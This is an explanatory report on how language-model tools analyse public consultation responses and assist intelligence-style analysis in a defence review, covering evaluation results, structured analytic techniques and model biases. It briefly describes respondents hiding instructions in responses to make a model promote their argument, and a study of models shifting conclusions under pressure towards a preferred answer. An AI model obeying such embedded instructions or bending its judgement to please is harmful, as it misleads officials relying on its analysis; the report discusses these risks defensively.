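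The largest test used responses to Pathways to Work, a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on disability benefits and employment support. The Incubator for AI, which built Consult, reports in its *Consult Evaluation* (2025) that 125 reviewers checked the tool's labels for 87,738 responses. Two people separately corrected the labels for 17,000 of these, and the agreement score between their versions was 0.710. One person corrected the labels for each of the other 70,738, and the agreement score between Consult's labels and the corrected versions was 0.816. The median check took 19 seconds. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's labels were closer to the reviewers' than the reviewers' were to each other.

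The design makes this result likely even for a mediocre tool, because every reviewer started from the tool's labels. Say Consult assigns themes A and B to a response, then one reviewer adds C and another removes B. Each reviewer's labels are one change away from Consult's but two changes away from the other reviewer's. Testing whether Consult does as well as a person would require some reviewers to label the responses without seeing its answers. In an earlier test that DSIT describes, two policy advisers labelled 600 responses themselves, and a supervisor decided the correct themes. Consult matched the supervisor 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the advisers. These figures give no credit for partial matches, and Consult then ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

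The Incubator for AI also tested Consult on responses that came through a campaign website, and Consult's scores rose sharply between two phases. In the earlier phase, it scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, on the same three questions, it scored about 0.86 against a single reviewer. The evaluation doesn't explain the rise. Officials may have improved the themes in between, as they did for the main consultation, or the later reviewers may have corrected less. A review team that saw a similar rise should find the cause before relying on the scores from either phase.

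The Department for Transport tested CAT with and without this head start. In its blind tests, people analysed 9,100 responses to 11 questions without seeing CAT's output. In live use, officials started from CAT's output and edited it.

| | People worked without CAT's output | People edited CAT's output |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that CAT found | 75% | 90% |
| Share of CAT's themes that matched people's | 50% | 91% |
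| F1 score for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The gap is widest in the middle row, where people working alone came up with only half of the themes that CAT produced, but officials who saw CAT's list kept nine in ten. Some of CAT's extra themes were probably real points that the people working alone had overlooked, and the officials were right to keep those. The officials may also have kept some themes because they were on the list, much as people's estimates stay close to a number they have just seen.

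The gap has other possible causes. The two designs used largely different questions, and CAT ran on better models in some of the live consultations. Paid online workers did much of the blind analysis, and another language model matched the themes. But a difference in subject can't explain the whole gap, because one consultation, on the national transport strategy, appears in both designs. On its three blind questions, CAT found an average of 75% of people's themes, and 60% of its own themes matched theirs. On its 19 live questions, the figures were 84% and 89%.

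A review team can protect itself with fairly little effort by having two officials read 100 to 200 responses and write their own list of themes before anyone opens the tool's list. The Department for Transport recommends reading that number when drawing up themes by hand. Reading 200 responses of the defence review's average length takes less than four hours. The officials then compare their list with the tool's and have to give a reason for each theme they add or drop.

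### How well people do it

People who do this work unaided also make mistakes. In DSIT's test, the two advisers chose the same themes only 62% of the time. They also made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping part of a response or putting a label in the wrong place. Human teams usually draw up their themes from a sample, and in very large consultations they sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses. A tool processes all of them, and its accuracy doesn't fall through tiredness.

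The Department for Transport found that CAT generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but most of those people were online workers, and they didn't agree very well. On one question, CAT and two of the department's researchers independently labelled the same 50 responses. On a scale that corrects for chance, agreement was 0.77 between the researchers and 0.60 between CAT and the researchers. Fifty responses are too few to establish whether trained analysts do better than CAT, but for a team that has such analysts, this result is a reason not to assume that the tool is as good as they are.

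Neither evaluation found that the tools performed noticeably worse for some groups of respondents than for others. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not. CAT's accuracy in assigning themes hardly varied with age, education, ethnicity or first language, although the respondents in this test came from an online panel and probably wrote better English than the general public.

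The Department for Transport estimates that CAT cuts the cost of a consultation with about 15,000 responses by 50% to 70%. The Scottish officials told Makinson and colleagues that Consult had left them more time to work out what the responses meant. These savings are a strong argument for using such a tool in a review with a fixed deadline, provided that the team spends some of the saved time reading responses.

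### A warning in a single response

Missing one unusual response may do more harm in a strategic review than in a consultation on bus fares. Suppose one engineer responding to the defence review reports that a missile's batteries fail in the cold. A tool with 80% recall has a 20% chance of missing the report. If three people report the fault and the tool's errors are independent, it has a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of missing all three. An 80% recall is plausible, since in the blind tests CAT found 75% of the themes that people identified and averaged 90% recall when assigning themes from a fixed list. But those figures come mostly from common themes, so the chance of missing a warning that only one person gives is probably higher.

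Even if the tool finds a warning that few people raised, the ranking can place it too low for readers to notice. The defence review had about 350 responses to each proposition, so a point made by one person would appear in about 0.3% of them and rank at the bottom of the list. The DWP evaluation checked whether Consult's errors changed the rankings, but it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. At that threshold, about 18 people would have to make the same point in the defence review for the check to include it.

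In the DWP test, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses as making a substantive point that no theme covered. The Incubator for AI took the low figure as reassurance that the list of themes was complete enough. But 4.5% comes to about 3,200 responses. Consult had no option to flag these responses, although they would be the ones to read first in a defence review.

Random checks are good for measuring ordinary errors but poor at finding rare warnings. CAT comes with a calculator that officials can use to work out how many responses to read. In one example, there are 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each appearing in at least 5% of the responses. Reading 120 responses gives 95% confidence of seeing every theme, but a 2.4% chance of including any particular response.

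CAT also searches separately for "golden insights", points that only a few respondents make but that matter for policy. In live use, officials kept 92% of those it proposed. The Department for Transport gives no separate blind result for this feature, so it is hard to tell how many such points CAT misses.

Summaries have a milder form of the same weakness. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well summaries by 18 models represented the opinions of 1,000 Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life. Participants stated whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. A model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary covered each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions that their holders considered unusual scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When an algorithm picked out opinions with unusual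 content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups differed by no more than 0.002, so the groups' unequal sizes do not explain the gaps.

These gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings agree only moderately well with human ratings. The study also didn't compare the language-model summaries with summaries written by people, and any summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave something out. Still, the errors are in the same direction, and a team that reads only summaries will tend to think opinion is more uniform than it is.

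The Independent Water Commission used Consult on answers to its questionnaire, while its policy experts individually read the long evidence that companies, regulators and charities had sent in other formats. A defence review could likewise have experts read the evidence from manufacturers, allied governments and serving officers. But this favours people whom the team already knows to be important. The engineer with the cold batteries, for example, may have written as a private citizen.

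In a review the size of the UK's, a secretariat of 20 could read every response in a day or two. Checking the themes at the same time would take longer. CAT's users took an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses, or 213 hours for 8,000, and most of those responses were much shorter than the defence review's. If the defence review's responses took twice as long to check, the same secretariat would need about three working days. A tired reader can overlook a warning too, but it would at least have been on their screen.

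### Running the analysis again with a second model

Rerunning the analysis with a different model takes much less effort. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. Each model correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule more than 90% of the time. But when the models chose their own themes, all four agreed on a comment's theme only 1.4% of the time.

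One comment came from a convenience store worker who feared that perishable food would spoil. One model labelled it "small store burden", another "inventory waste" and two "small business impact", all of which are reasonable. The researchers grouped labels with similar meanings before comparing them, but probably not perfectly, so the 1.4% may exaggerate the disagreement. Even with a fixed list of 17 categories from human experts, all four models agreed on only 30% of comments. Their themes matched a person's between 41% and 70% of the time. A tool's accuracy in identifying support and opposition is therefore not a reliable indicator of its accuracy in identifying themes.

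Najera and colleagues propose keeping the models' readings side by side and having people look at the comments where the models disagree. In a sample of 40 comments, one person labelled each comment and then saw the models' labels. The person changed 21 labels, adopting a model's label in 12 cases and choosing a new one in nine. The result is only suggestive because it comes from one reader, but seeing several readings seems to have prompted some fresh thought as well as some copying.

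A review team can ask another company's model to generate its own list of themes, and check that list for any missing from the original. The team can then have that model assign the approved themes, and read the responses on which the two models differ. If there are thousands of these, the team should start with the themes that bear on a decision. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on similar text can overlook the same point. But the exercise costs only a few hundred pounds to run on 50,000 responses, so there is little reason to skip it.

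### Responses written with AI

Respondents can use language models too, which makes counting responses less reliable. Campaigns already generate much of the response to some consultations. The Independent Water Commission received 48,345 of its 50,114 responses through campaigns. It could identify these because they arrived through the organisers' own surveys or, for one campaign of 970 responses, followed a single template. With a language model, an organiser can give each supporter a differently worded letter with a different anecdote. To the review team, these letters would look like the work of many people who had reached the same conclusion independently.

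Tools may also identify points more reliably in AI-written text. The Department for Transport cites work by Francis and colleagues, who tested 20 models. The models identified 46% to 80% of the themes that people had identified, and did much better on AI-generated responses. If this holds in real consultations, a tool may miss some of the points in a sergeant's rambling response while capturing all those in a lobbyist's polished, AI-written one.

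A respondent could also hide instructions in their response, for example telling the model to treat their argument as a main theme. The Department for Transport is still testing CAT against such attacks.

Rejecting responses because a model helped to write them would be a mistake. A small charity, or a soldier who finds writing difficult, may use one to express a real concern, and software that detects AI-written text can't tell a real concern from an invented one. The team can instead ask respondents how they know what they claim, and group responses that make the same argument, however they word it. The number of responses still matters on subjects such as military housing, where it is useful to know how many families have a problem. It matters much less on technical questions. If a thousand letters claim that a missile's batteries fail in the cold, the team still needs to hear from someone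 who has tested the batteries.

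## Weighing competing explanations

Once a review team has read its evidence, it has to decide what the evidence means. A rival state that has been enlarging its army for three years, for instance, may be planning an attack, may fear one itself, or may be trying to please voters and generals at home. Each explanation calls for different forces, and the same facts usually fit more than one.

Intelligence agencies approach this problem with written procedures called structured analytic techniques. A language model can now carry out most of the steps in minutes. Whether this helps a review team depends partly on how well the procedures work when people follow them, and they have performed worse in tests than their popularity suggests.

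### Where the techniques came from

Richards Heuer and Jack Davis, two specialists in American intelligence analysis methods, introduced many of the early techniques. Heuer's best-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, is meant to counter *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to explain away the rest. For example, someone set on buying a particular car might reread the good reviews and blame the bad ones on careless drivers.

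For years, these methods were optional for analysts. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) recount in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* that this changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq exposed serious intelligence failures. The American agencies' joint 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes had been badly wrong. In 2004, Congress passed an intelligence reform act that required analysts to use structured techniques.

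The same act led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets nine standards for how analysts reason and write. The standards, listed in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), require analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and analyse alternatives, among other things. Britain made similar reforms and, according to *What Analysts Need Understand*, appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis in the Cabinet Office. The Ministry of Defence's handbook for analysts includes Heuer's technique, so some officials working on a defence review have probably learned it.

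### The analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

The analyst begins by listing every plausible explanation. They should exclude one another and, ideally, cover all the possibilities. The analyst then lists the evidence, draws a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how well the two fit. The scale runs from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (highly consistent). Here is an invented table for the rival's build-up:

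| Evidence | It is preparing to attack | It fears an attack | It is spending for domestic reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its defence budget has risen by a third | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| It has bought mobile bridges for crossing rivers | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| It has laid minefields on its own side of the border | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Its ammunition stocks have barely grown | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| It has moved field hospitals to the border | +2 | +1 | −2 |
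| Total of the negative ratings | −3 | −2 | −3 |

The analyst fills in the table one row at a time, comparing each piece of evidence with all three explanations before moving to the next. They then remove the rows that fit every explanation equally well. The budget is one of these, although it is probably the fact newspapers reported most.

The last row adds up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the smallest total is the most likely, which here is that the rival fears an attack. The positive ratings don't count because evidence that fits a favourite explanation often fits the others too. An official convinced that an attack is coming could keep citing the bridges and hospitals, but to use the table, that official must also explain the ammunition.

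Next, the analyst tests how much the conclusion depends on a few important items. If the ammunition report is wrong and the analyst removes its row, "preparing to attack" and "fears an attack" tie at −1. The team should therefore check that report first. Finally, the analyst reports how likely each explanation is, including the losing ones, and lists future events that would change the conclusion, such as a large order for shells.

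However, ignoring the positive ratings discards evidence that can change the result. If the team added up every rating in the four remaining rows, "preparing to attack" and "fears an attack" would tie at +1. Mandel and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one explanation strongly fits four pieces of evidence and strongly conflicts with a fifth. It loses to an explanation that has almost no bearing on the first four and mildly conflicts with the fifth. They suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's point that a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. A single piece of evidence rarely disproves a claim about a country's intentions.

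The table also has no place for the *base rate*, which is how often something happens across similar cases. If only one in twenty such build-ups has ended in an attack, the team should start out sceptical that this one is preparation for an attack, but the procedure doesn't include that step.

### What tests of the technique found

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of just over a year's experience. A randomly chosen half received half a day's training in the technique and were required to use it. The others worked however they liked. The task was to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each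 tribe. The researchers could calculate the right answer from this information. It was a tribe with a 46% chance of being his.

| | Trained in the technique | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 64% | 100% |
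| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

The trained analysts were more thorough but hardly more accurate. Guessing would have found the right tribe 25% of the time. Only five of the 25 trained analysts relied on the negative ratings alone, as instructed, while 19 combined evidence for and against. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when an organisation teaches the technique, which is what a review team needs to know, than of how well the technique works when analysts follow it.

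Mandel and colleagues analysed probabilities given by the same 50 analysts, so their paper adds detail but is not a second independent test. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% among the trained analysts and 154% among the others. The trained group's errors were also slightly larger, though that difference could be due to chance. The trained analysts were much better at judging which evidence was useful, but they did not use this insight to give more accurate answers. Their ratings of usefulness had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group.

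Simple arithmetic helped more than the training did. An analyst who gives the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% has assigned 120% in total, and subtracting five points from each brings the total to 100%. This correction cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts increased the reduction to 61%, and most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three people. Averaging random numbers also reduced the error, so much of the benefit came from smoothing out extreme answers. But averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from real analysts. A review team that already collects sealed estimates can do all this in a spreadsheet.

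The tribe puzzle is much tidier than a defence review, because every explanation is supplied and every fact is true. Dhami and colleagues reply that if the technique doesn't help with a neat problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. That is a fair point about scoring explanations, but less convincing about finding them. Nobody in the experiment had to think of a fifth tribe, and the technique might be useful because it makes people look for explanations they weren't given.

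Other experiments have used messier material. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability. Another experiment applied the version of the technique that the Cabinet Office teaches British analysts to a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq. The technique had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the extra weight people gave to evidence because of its place in the sequence. That experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so it doesn't rule one out. But together, the six published experiments on the technique show little or no improvement in judgement and some signs of harm.

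Dhami and colleagues cite a broader critique by Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), which warns that structured techniques can make judgements less consistent. Even the small table above needs 15 ratings, and an analyst could give a different answer for any of them on another occasion. Only one of Dhami's 25 trained analysts applied the rating scale consistently. Chang and Tetlock also point out that correcting one bias can produce the opposite bias. A technique that encourages doubt carries this risk because analysts may already doubt too much. Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident.

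### The case for a written record

Gustafson defends the techniques in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, arguing that their main value is in making reasoning transparent and defensible, even if the gains in accuracy are modest. Other people can check a written table for weak steps, and the organisation can return to it years later to learn from what went wrong. Gustafson also believes that using the techniques reduces the risk of a catastrophic misjudgement. The experiments can't confirm or refute this, because all of them were far too small to measure rare disasters.

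*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a RAND report, offers some support for structured techniques. Its largest sample was 29 long assessments that the CIA published internally over two weeks in July 2014. Six explicitly used a structured technique, but none used the analysis of competing hypotheses. Three developed alternative scenarios, one checked the assumptions behind a common view, one set two teams to argue opposite cases, and one listed warning signs. In this sample and two smaller ones, papers that used a technique generally covered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue.

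Covering more outcomes is useful in a strategic review, given General Barrons's complaint that earlier reviews failed because nobody foresaw what happened next. But RAND did not measure accuracy, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for topics that already had many possible outcomes. Analysts also told RAND that the techniques took too long.

The tables also don't always make an analyst's reasoning transparent. Nine of the 25 trained analysts in Dhami's study reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table, so a minister who read one of those tables would learn little about why the analyst believed the conclusion. But a colleague could notice the mismatch and ask about it, which nobody can do when the reasoning stays in the analyst's head. The table is still worth having if someone compares it with the conclusion.

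### When a model proposes the explanations

A model's most promising use is at the start, when the team lists possible explanations. One of the listed explanations will always rank first in the table, and nothing in the table shows whether the true one is missing. The rival in the example might be arming against a third country on its other border. That would explain the mines, which would hold the quiet frontier while the army was busy elsewhere. If nobody adds a fourth column for this explanation, the team will never test it, however carefully they rate the other three.

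Language models have become good at proposing explanations for a set of facts. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases built from accident investigations, financial analyses, scientific papers and similar documents. They removed the conclusions, gave the models the remaining facts, and asked for explanations worth investigating. Another model then compared the answers in pairs, with their sources hidden. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above the explanations taken from the experts' own documents. The top win rate was about 71%, compared with 58% for the experts' explanations.

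This result does not clearly show that models outperform experts. A model judged the explanations and may favour the way models write, although Zhong and colleagues report that its rankings agreed strongly with those of human experts. The experts' explanations came from finished reports, which usually leave out ideas that the experts considered and dropped. In safety investigations, probably the closest of the six fields to intelligence work, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above the experts.

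The choice of model made a large difference. Kimi K2.5 won 9% of its comparisons, while its successor, Kimi K2.6, won 58%. A team that gave up on this use after a disappointing trial a year ago has reason to try again. Telling the models to follow structured analytic techniques had mixed effects, depending on the model, so a team can't assume that adding Heuer's steps to the prompt will improve the list.

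Explanations in a long list can also overlap. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law and policy, described an early attempt to have ChatGPT apply Heuer's technique to the war in Ukraine. ChatGPT produced three hypotheses: Russia would use nuclear weapons, would fight only a conventional war, or would use nuclear weapons only as a bargaining tool. The last two can both be true, since a country can threaten nuclear use while fighting conventionally, so ranking one above the other means little. Lawfare compared the result to a first draft by an entry-level analyst. Current models are far better, but officials can still check for overlap in a minute by asking, for each pair of explanations, whether both could be true.

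The officials should write down their own explanations before they see the model's, for the same reason that they should seal their estimates. They can then ask that model, and a second company's model, what is missing. Reserving some probability, such as 10%, for "none of these" also helps, because a team that does so will word its conclusion more carefully than one that divides the full 100% among the explanations it has listed.

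### When a model fills in the table

With ten explanations and 200 pieces of evidence, the table has 2,000 cells. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 17 hours to fill them in, which helps to explain why analysts find the technique slow. A model can fill them in within minutes. It can also rate every cell by the same written rule, which people find difficult. In Dhami's experiment, four of the five analysts who consistently applied their rating rule chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who didn't. The sample is small, and the consistent analysts may simply have been better analysts, but a model could plausibly help by making the ratings more consistent.

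The team first has to decide what the ratings mean. Mandel and colleagues point out that the technique never defines "consistent". It might mean how likely the evidence is if the explanation is true, or how likely the explanation is given the evidence, and these probabilities can differ widely. A country about to attack will almost certainly move field hospitals to the border, but most countries that do this never attack. In the Ministry of Defence's handbook, analysts ask the better question, which is how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true. The team should put that question in the prompt word for word.

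Models may also rate explanations too leniently. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, Ganum and Atashbar (2026) found that models' ratings tended to be higher and closer together than economists' ratings. They tested older models on a different subject, but a similar tendency would matter here. If a model changed every −2 in the example to −1, all three explanations would tie at −2, and the team couldn't use the table to choose between them.

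A hint about the preferred answer could distort a model's ratings more than a gentle rating scale does. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested whether 14 leading models kept to their conclusions when pressed towards a particular answer. The models that were most often right under neutral conditions were often the ones that shifted most, so a team that picks the model with the best test scores may get one that is easier to sway. The team should first get ratings without including its own view in the prompt, then repeat the exercise with a view deliberately added. If the ratings change when an official mentions that the minister expects an attack, the team has reason to trust them less.

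The same prompt can also produce different ratings from one run to the next, so the team can run it ten times and check which cells in the table change. If the ammunition rating varies between −2 and 0, the evidence is ambiguous or the question is badly worded, and a person should settle it. Ratings that stay the same may still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same misreading ten times.

### Counting one source twice

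Large evidence files are most often misleading because one fact appears in them several times. In the table, a newspaper article about the mobile bridges and the think-tank report that the article copied might each get a row. The extra −1 would lower the score for "fears an attack" to −3, and the three explanations would tie even though nobody had learned anything new.

Probabilities show the size of the error more clearly. Suppose that the team starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the rival is preparing to attack, which is a 20% chance. Two reports arrive, and each favours that explanation 3 to 1, meaning that such a report is three times as likely to appear if the rival is preparing to attack as it is if the rival isn't. To update the odds, the team multiplies them by 3 for each independent report:

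1/4 × 3 × 3 = 9/4, or odds of 9 to 4, which is 9 ÷ 13 = 69%

If both reports rest on the same source, the second adds nothing, and the team should multiply only once:

1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or odds of 3 to 4, which is 3 ÷ 7 = 43%

The mistake changes the judgement from "probably not" to "probably". Counting a third copy of the same report would raise the chance of an attack to 87%. Real cases often lie between full copying and full independence, because the second author may have made a few enquiries. If those enquiries favour an attack by only 1.5 to 1, the chance of an attack is 53%.

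Analysts already mistake copies of one report for independent evidence. The analysis of competing hypotheses does little to prevent this, because analysts rate one item of evidence at a time and don't have to check how the items are related. Using a language model adds new ways to make the mistake. If three articles repeat the same report, the model can summarise each in different words, which hides the copying. If the original report was in its training data, the model may also present the same claim as background knowledge. And if someone saves the model's summary in the evidence file, the next search may return that summary as another source.

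To avoid counting the same source twice, reviewers should add a column to the evidence list that records where each item originally came from. A model can do much of this work because it can quickly find shared phrases, figures and mistakes across hundreds of documents. An official should then personally trace the few items that decide the result, because two reports can rely on the same secret source even if they have no wording in common. Reviewers should also test whether the model counts copies as separate evidence by adding a reworded copy of one report to the file and checking whether the model's confidence rises.

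### When a model writes the assessment

A written summary can hide how close the result was. "The build-up is primarily defensive" reads as a firm finding, but in the example it would rest on a one-point margin and a single report about ammunition. A model asked for a clear summary can easily produce that sentence, and so can an official working to a page limit. The ICD 203 standards exist largely to stop such a close judgment from reaching a minister as a firm finding.

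McMahon sets out what a model would have to do to meet two of the nine standards, on separating information from judgement and on analysing alternatives. It would have to cite its sources so that an analyst could check them, mark exact quotations, and keep interpretation separate from the facts. For example, if a surveillance team reports that a suspect drove through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street, the summary should give those details before it suggests that the suspect was trying to lose a pursuer. The model would also have to explain why each alternative was less persuasive than the main judgement. McMahon thinks that models may well manage this, but insists that the analyst must remain responsible for the assessment either way.

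There is little direct evidence on whether language models manage to weigh competing explanations. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit poses this as a question for researchers and offers no results. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the research, found no paper showing a system that fully met a similar standard. That standard required every claim to be traceable, confidence levels to match how often the claims are right, disagreements between sources to be visible, and an analyst to review the result. One study in the survey found that models could produce structured drafts early in an investigation, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on the hardest question, who had carried out a complex cyberattack.

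Many human assessments would fail this demanding test too. Artner and colleagues found that few of the papers they read consistently described how reliable their sources were. A model that cited a source for every sentence would improve on that, provided the sources supported the sentences.

Some newer tools keep competing judgements visible instead of merging them into one text. With *GroundWork* (2026), an analyst writes two rival five-year judgements, evaluates both against a collection of documents, and can see how the claims and evidence connect. The analyst commits to the judgements before the tool helps test them, which is the safer order. Its developers evaluated it through worked scenarios and experts' comments, so nobody yet knows whether it makes analysts more accurate.

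### Tool or co-author

Some American intelligence scholars argue that it is misleading to say a language model "helps" with analysis. In their view, satellites, databases and faster computers changed what analysts had to work with, but people still did the reasoning. A language model takes part in the reasoning because it suggests explanations, selects what a summary includes and joins the pieces into a story. A persuasive colleague does this too, but the model is involved at every stage, and every member of the team may be consulting the same one.

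On this view, a model can change a review's conclusion even if it doesn't state one. Analysts may give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, and settle on whichever interpretation is most common in the model's training data. Junior staff who take their questions to a model have fewer of the conversations with senior colleagues that teach judgement. When time is short, analysts approve the model's interpretation of the evidence instead of working out their own.

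People who make this argument sometimes add that models only rearrange patterns and can't produce new knowledge. That claim is hard to reconcile with models whose explanations rank above experts', and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. The better a model's suggestions are, the more of them people will adopt, and the more of the reasoning the model will have written. Nobody has measured this across a whole review. But officials who started from the Department for Transport tool's list of themes kept most of it, and they could well do the same with a ready-made list of explanations.

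A team can use a model to help build the table and still find out what the model contributed. For the two or three judgements that matter most to the review, two officials can work through the table without a model while their colleagues use one. The two groups can then compare their columns and ratings. With five explanations and 20 pieces of evidence, this takes the pair about a day. Where the tables differ, the team can debate a specific question, such as whether low ammunition stocks count against any attack or only against one this year.

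## Generating and comparing options

Suppose a review team has concluded that a rival is arming because it fears attack. Ministers could respond by buying air defences, offering talks, moving troops to the border or doing nothing new, and most of these would take money from something else. A language model can suggest responses the team has missed. It can also rank the responses the team has already listed, which is riskier.

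Ranking policies involves deciding what matters most. Ministers answer to voters for those decisions. A model's ranking partly reflects its training, and its recommendations may change little whatever evidence the team gives it.

### How training produces preferences

A model learns by predicting the next words in a very large amount of text. If writers usually praise an idea, the model will most likely praise it too. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers the raters liked. This training can give the model a preference, in the sense that it picks one kind of option more often than the facts justify, even if it doesn't want anything.

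*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) attributes both the good and the bad performance of language models to their sensitivity to how often things appear in the training data. On this account, a model should be good at setting out the standard case for a well-known policy and less reliable on one that few people have written about.

A model's slight preference can also become a nearly fixed answer. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested whether models could vary their answers according to set probabilities, and all of them consistently gave whichever answer was marginally more probable. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes a similar pattern. When models repeatedly chose between options with uncertain payoffs, small, accidental differences between the options led to stable preferences.

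Suppose 55 of every 100 articles on the subject favour drones over artillery. A panel of the 100 authors would vote 55 to 45, but a model that always followed the more common view would recommend drones every time. An official who asked it once would get a confident recommendation and would not learn how evenly the authors were split.

### The study of strategic advice

Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina looked for such preferences in advice to companies. University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* says they gave seven leading models seven basic strategic choices, each with two alternatives. They also varied the company, for example between a start-up and a conglomerate. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that they ran 15,000 simulations and that the models included GPT-5, Claude,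 Gemini and Grok. The questions included whether a company should put long-term or short-term growth first, and whether it should use technology to automate its workers' jobs or to augment them (help people do the jobs better).

Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, says the models chose the same fashionable strategies "almost uniformly", regardless of context, a pattern the researchers call "trendslop". The models leaned towards augmentation and the long term, for example. Their choices should have varied if they had been responding to each company's situation.

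An official who suspected such a preference would probably reword the question or ask for the pros and cons. The researchers tried both, and in many cases the strong preference remained. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both alternatives, which is little help to an organisation that can pursue only one, even if it sounds balanced.

The study has no correct answers to score the models against. Long-term growth may be the better choice for most companies, in which case some of the uniformity was good advice. But a start-up with three months' cash left needs different advice from a conglomerate. The wording of the alternatives probably mattered too. Rogelberg explains that models pick up the connotations of words from their training data, so "augmentation" seems progressive and "commoditization" outdated. A team can guard against this by giving its options plain names, such as "buy 5,000 drones"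 instead of "transform the force".

Levina compares the models to a junior consultant who repeats what is popular. Human consultants follow fashions too, but a minister who hires three consultancies may get advice shaped by different fashions, whereas a department that buys one model gets the same fashion in every paper.

### From business to government

Models probably acquire these preferences in much the same way in defence, which also has its fashionable words. One of the business choices also resembles the main contest in the UK review, which General Barrons described as a choice between forces that are ready now and the technology of the 2030s and 2040s. A model that favours the long term for companies might favour future technology for armies, even if ammunition stores were nearly empty. This is a guess, since the study did not cover defence.

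Uniform advice has different drawbacks for governments than for companies. A company that adopts the same strategy as all its competitors loses its advantage over them. Allied governments often gain from making the same choices, because they can share ammunition and spare parts. But a rival government can put the same question to the same model, and if the model's answers hardly vary, it will have a fair idea of the advice ministers are getting.

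General-purpose models are also trained on public information about government. The decisive evidence in a defence review is often classified, and official accounts of past strategies tend to be more favourable than private ones. A model is therefore likely to give a better account of the public case for a policy than of the reasons it failed.

### Advice on foreign policy

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, has worked with the AI company Scale AI to test models on foreign policy. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 scenarios written by specialists, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void because it considers the terms unequal, and the disputed land holds important natural resources. The model must advise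 the state either to accept the existing border or to send troops into the area and negotiate from there. The researchers produced 66,473 questions by putting different pairs of countries into the same scenarios, and gave these questions to seven models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the least likely to recommend escalation, and Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B the most likely. Llama 3.1 8B recommended force at a 26% higher rate than the larger Llama 3.1 70B, so a ministry that tests a large model and then switches to a cheaper version should test again. Differences between models were statistically significant only in the escalation scenarios. The models gave similar recommendations on cooperation, and each recommended it more than three-quarters of the time to each of the five main countries studied. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* warns that this tendency to recommend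 cooperation may not suit a period of growing competition between great powers.

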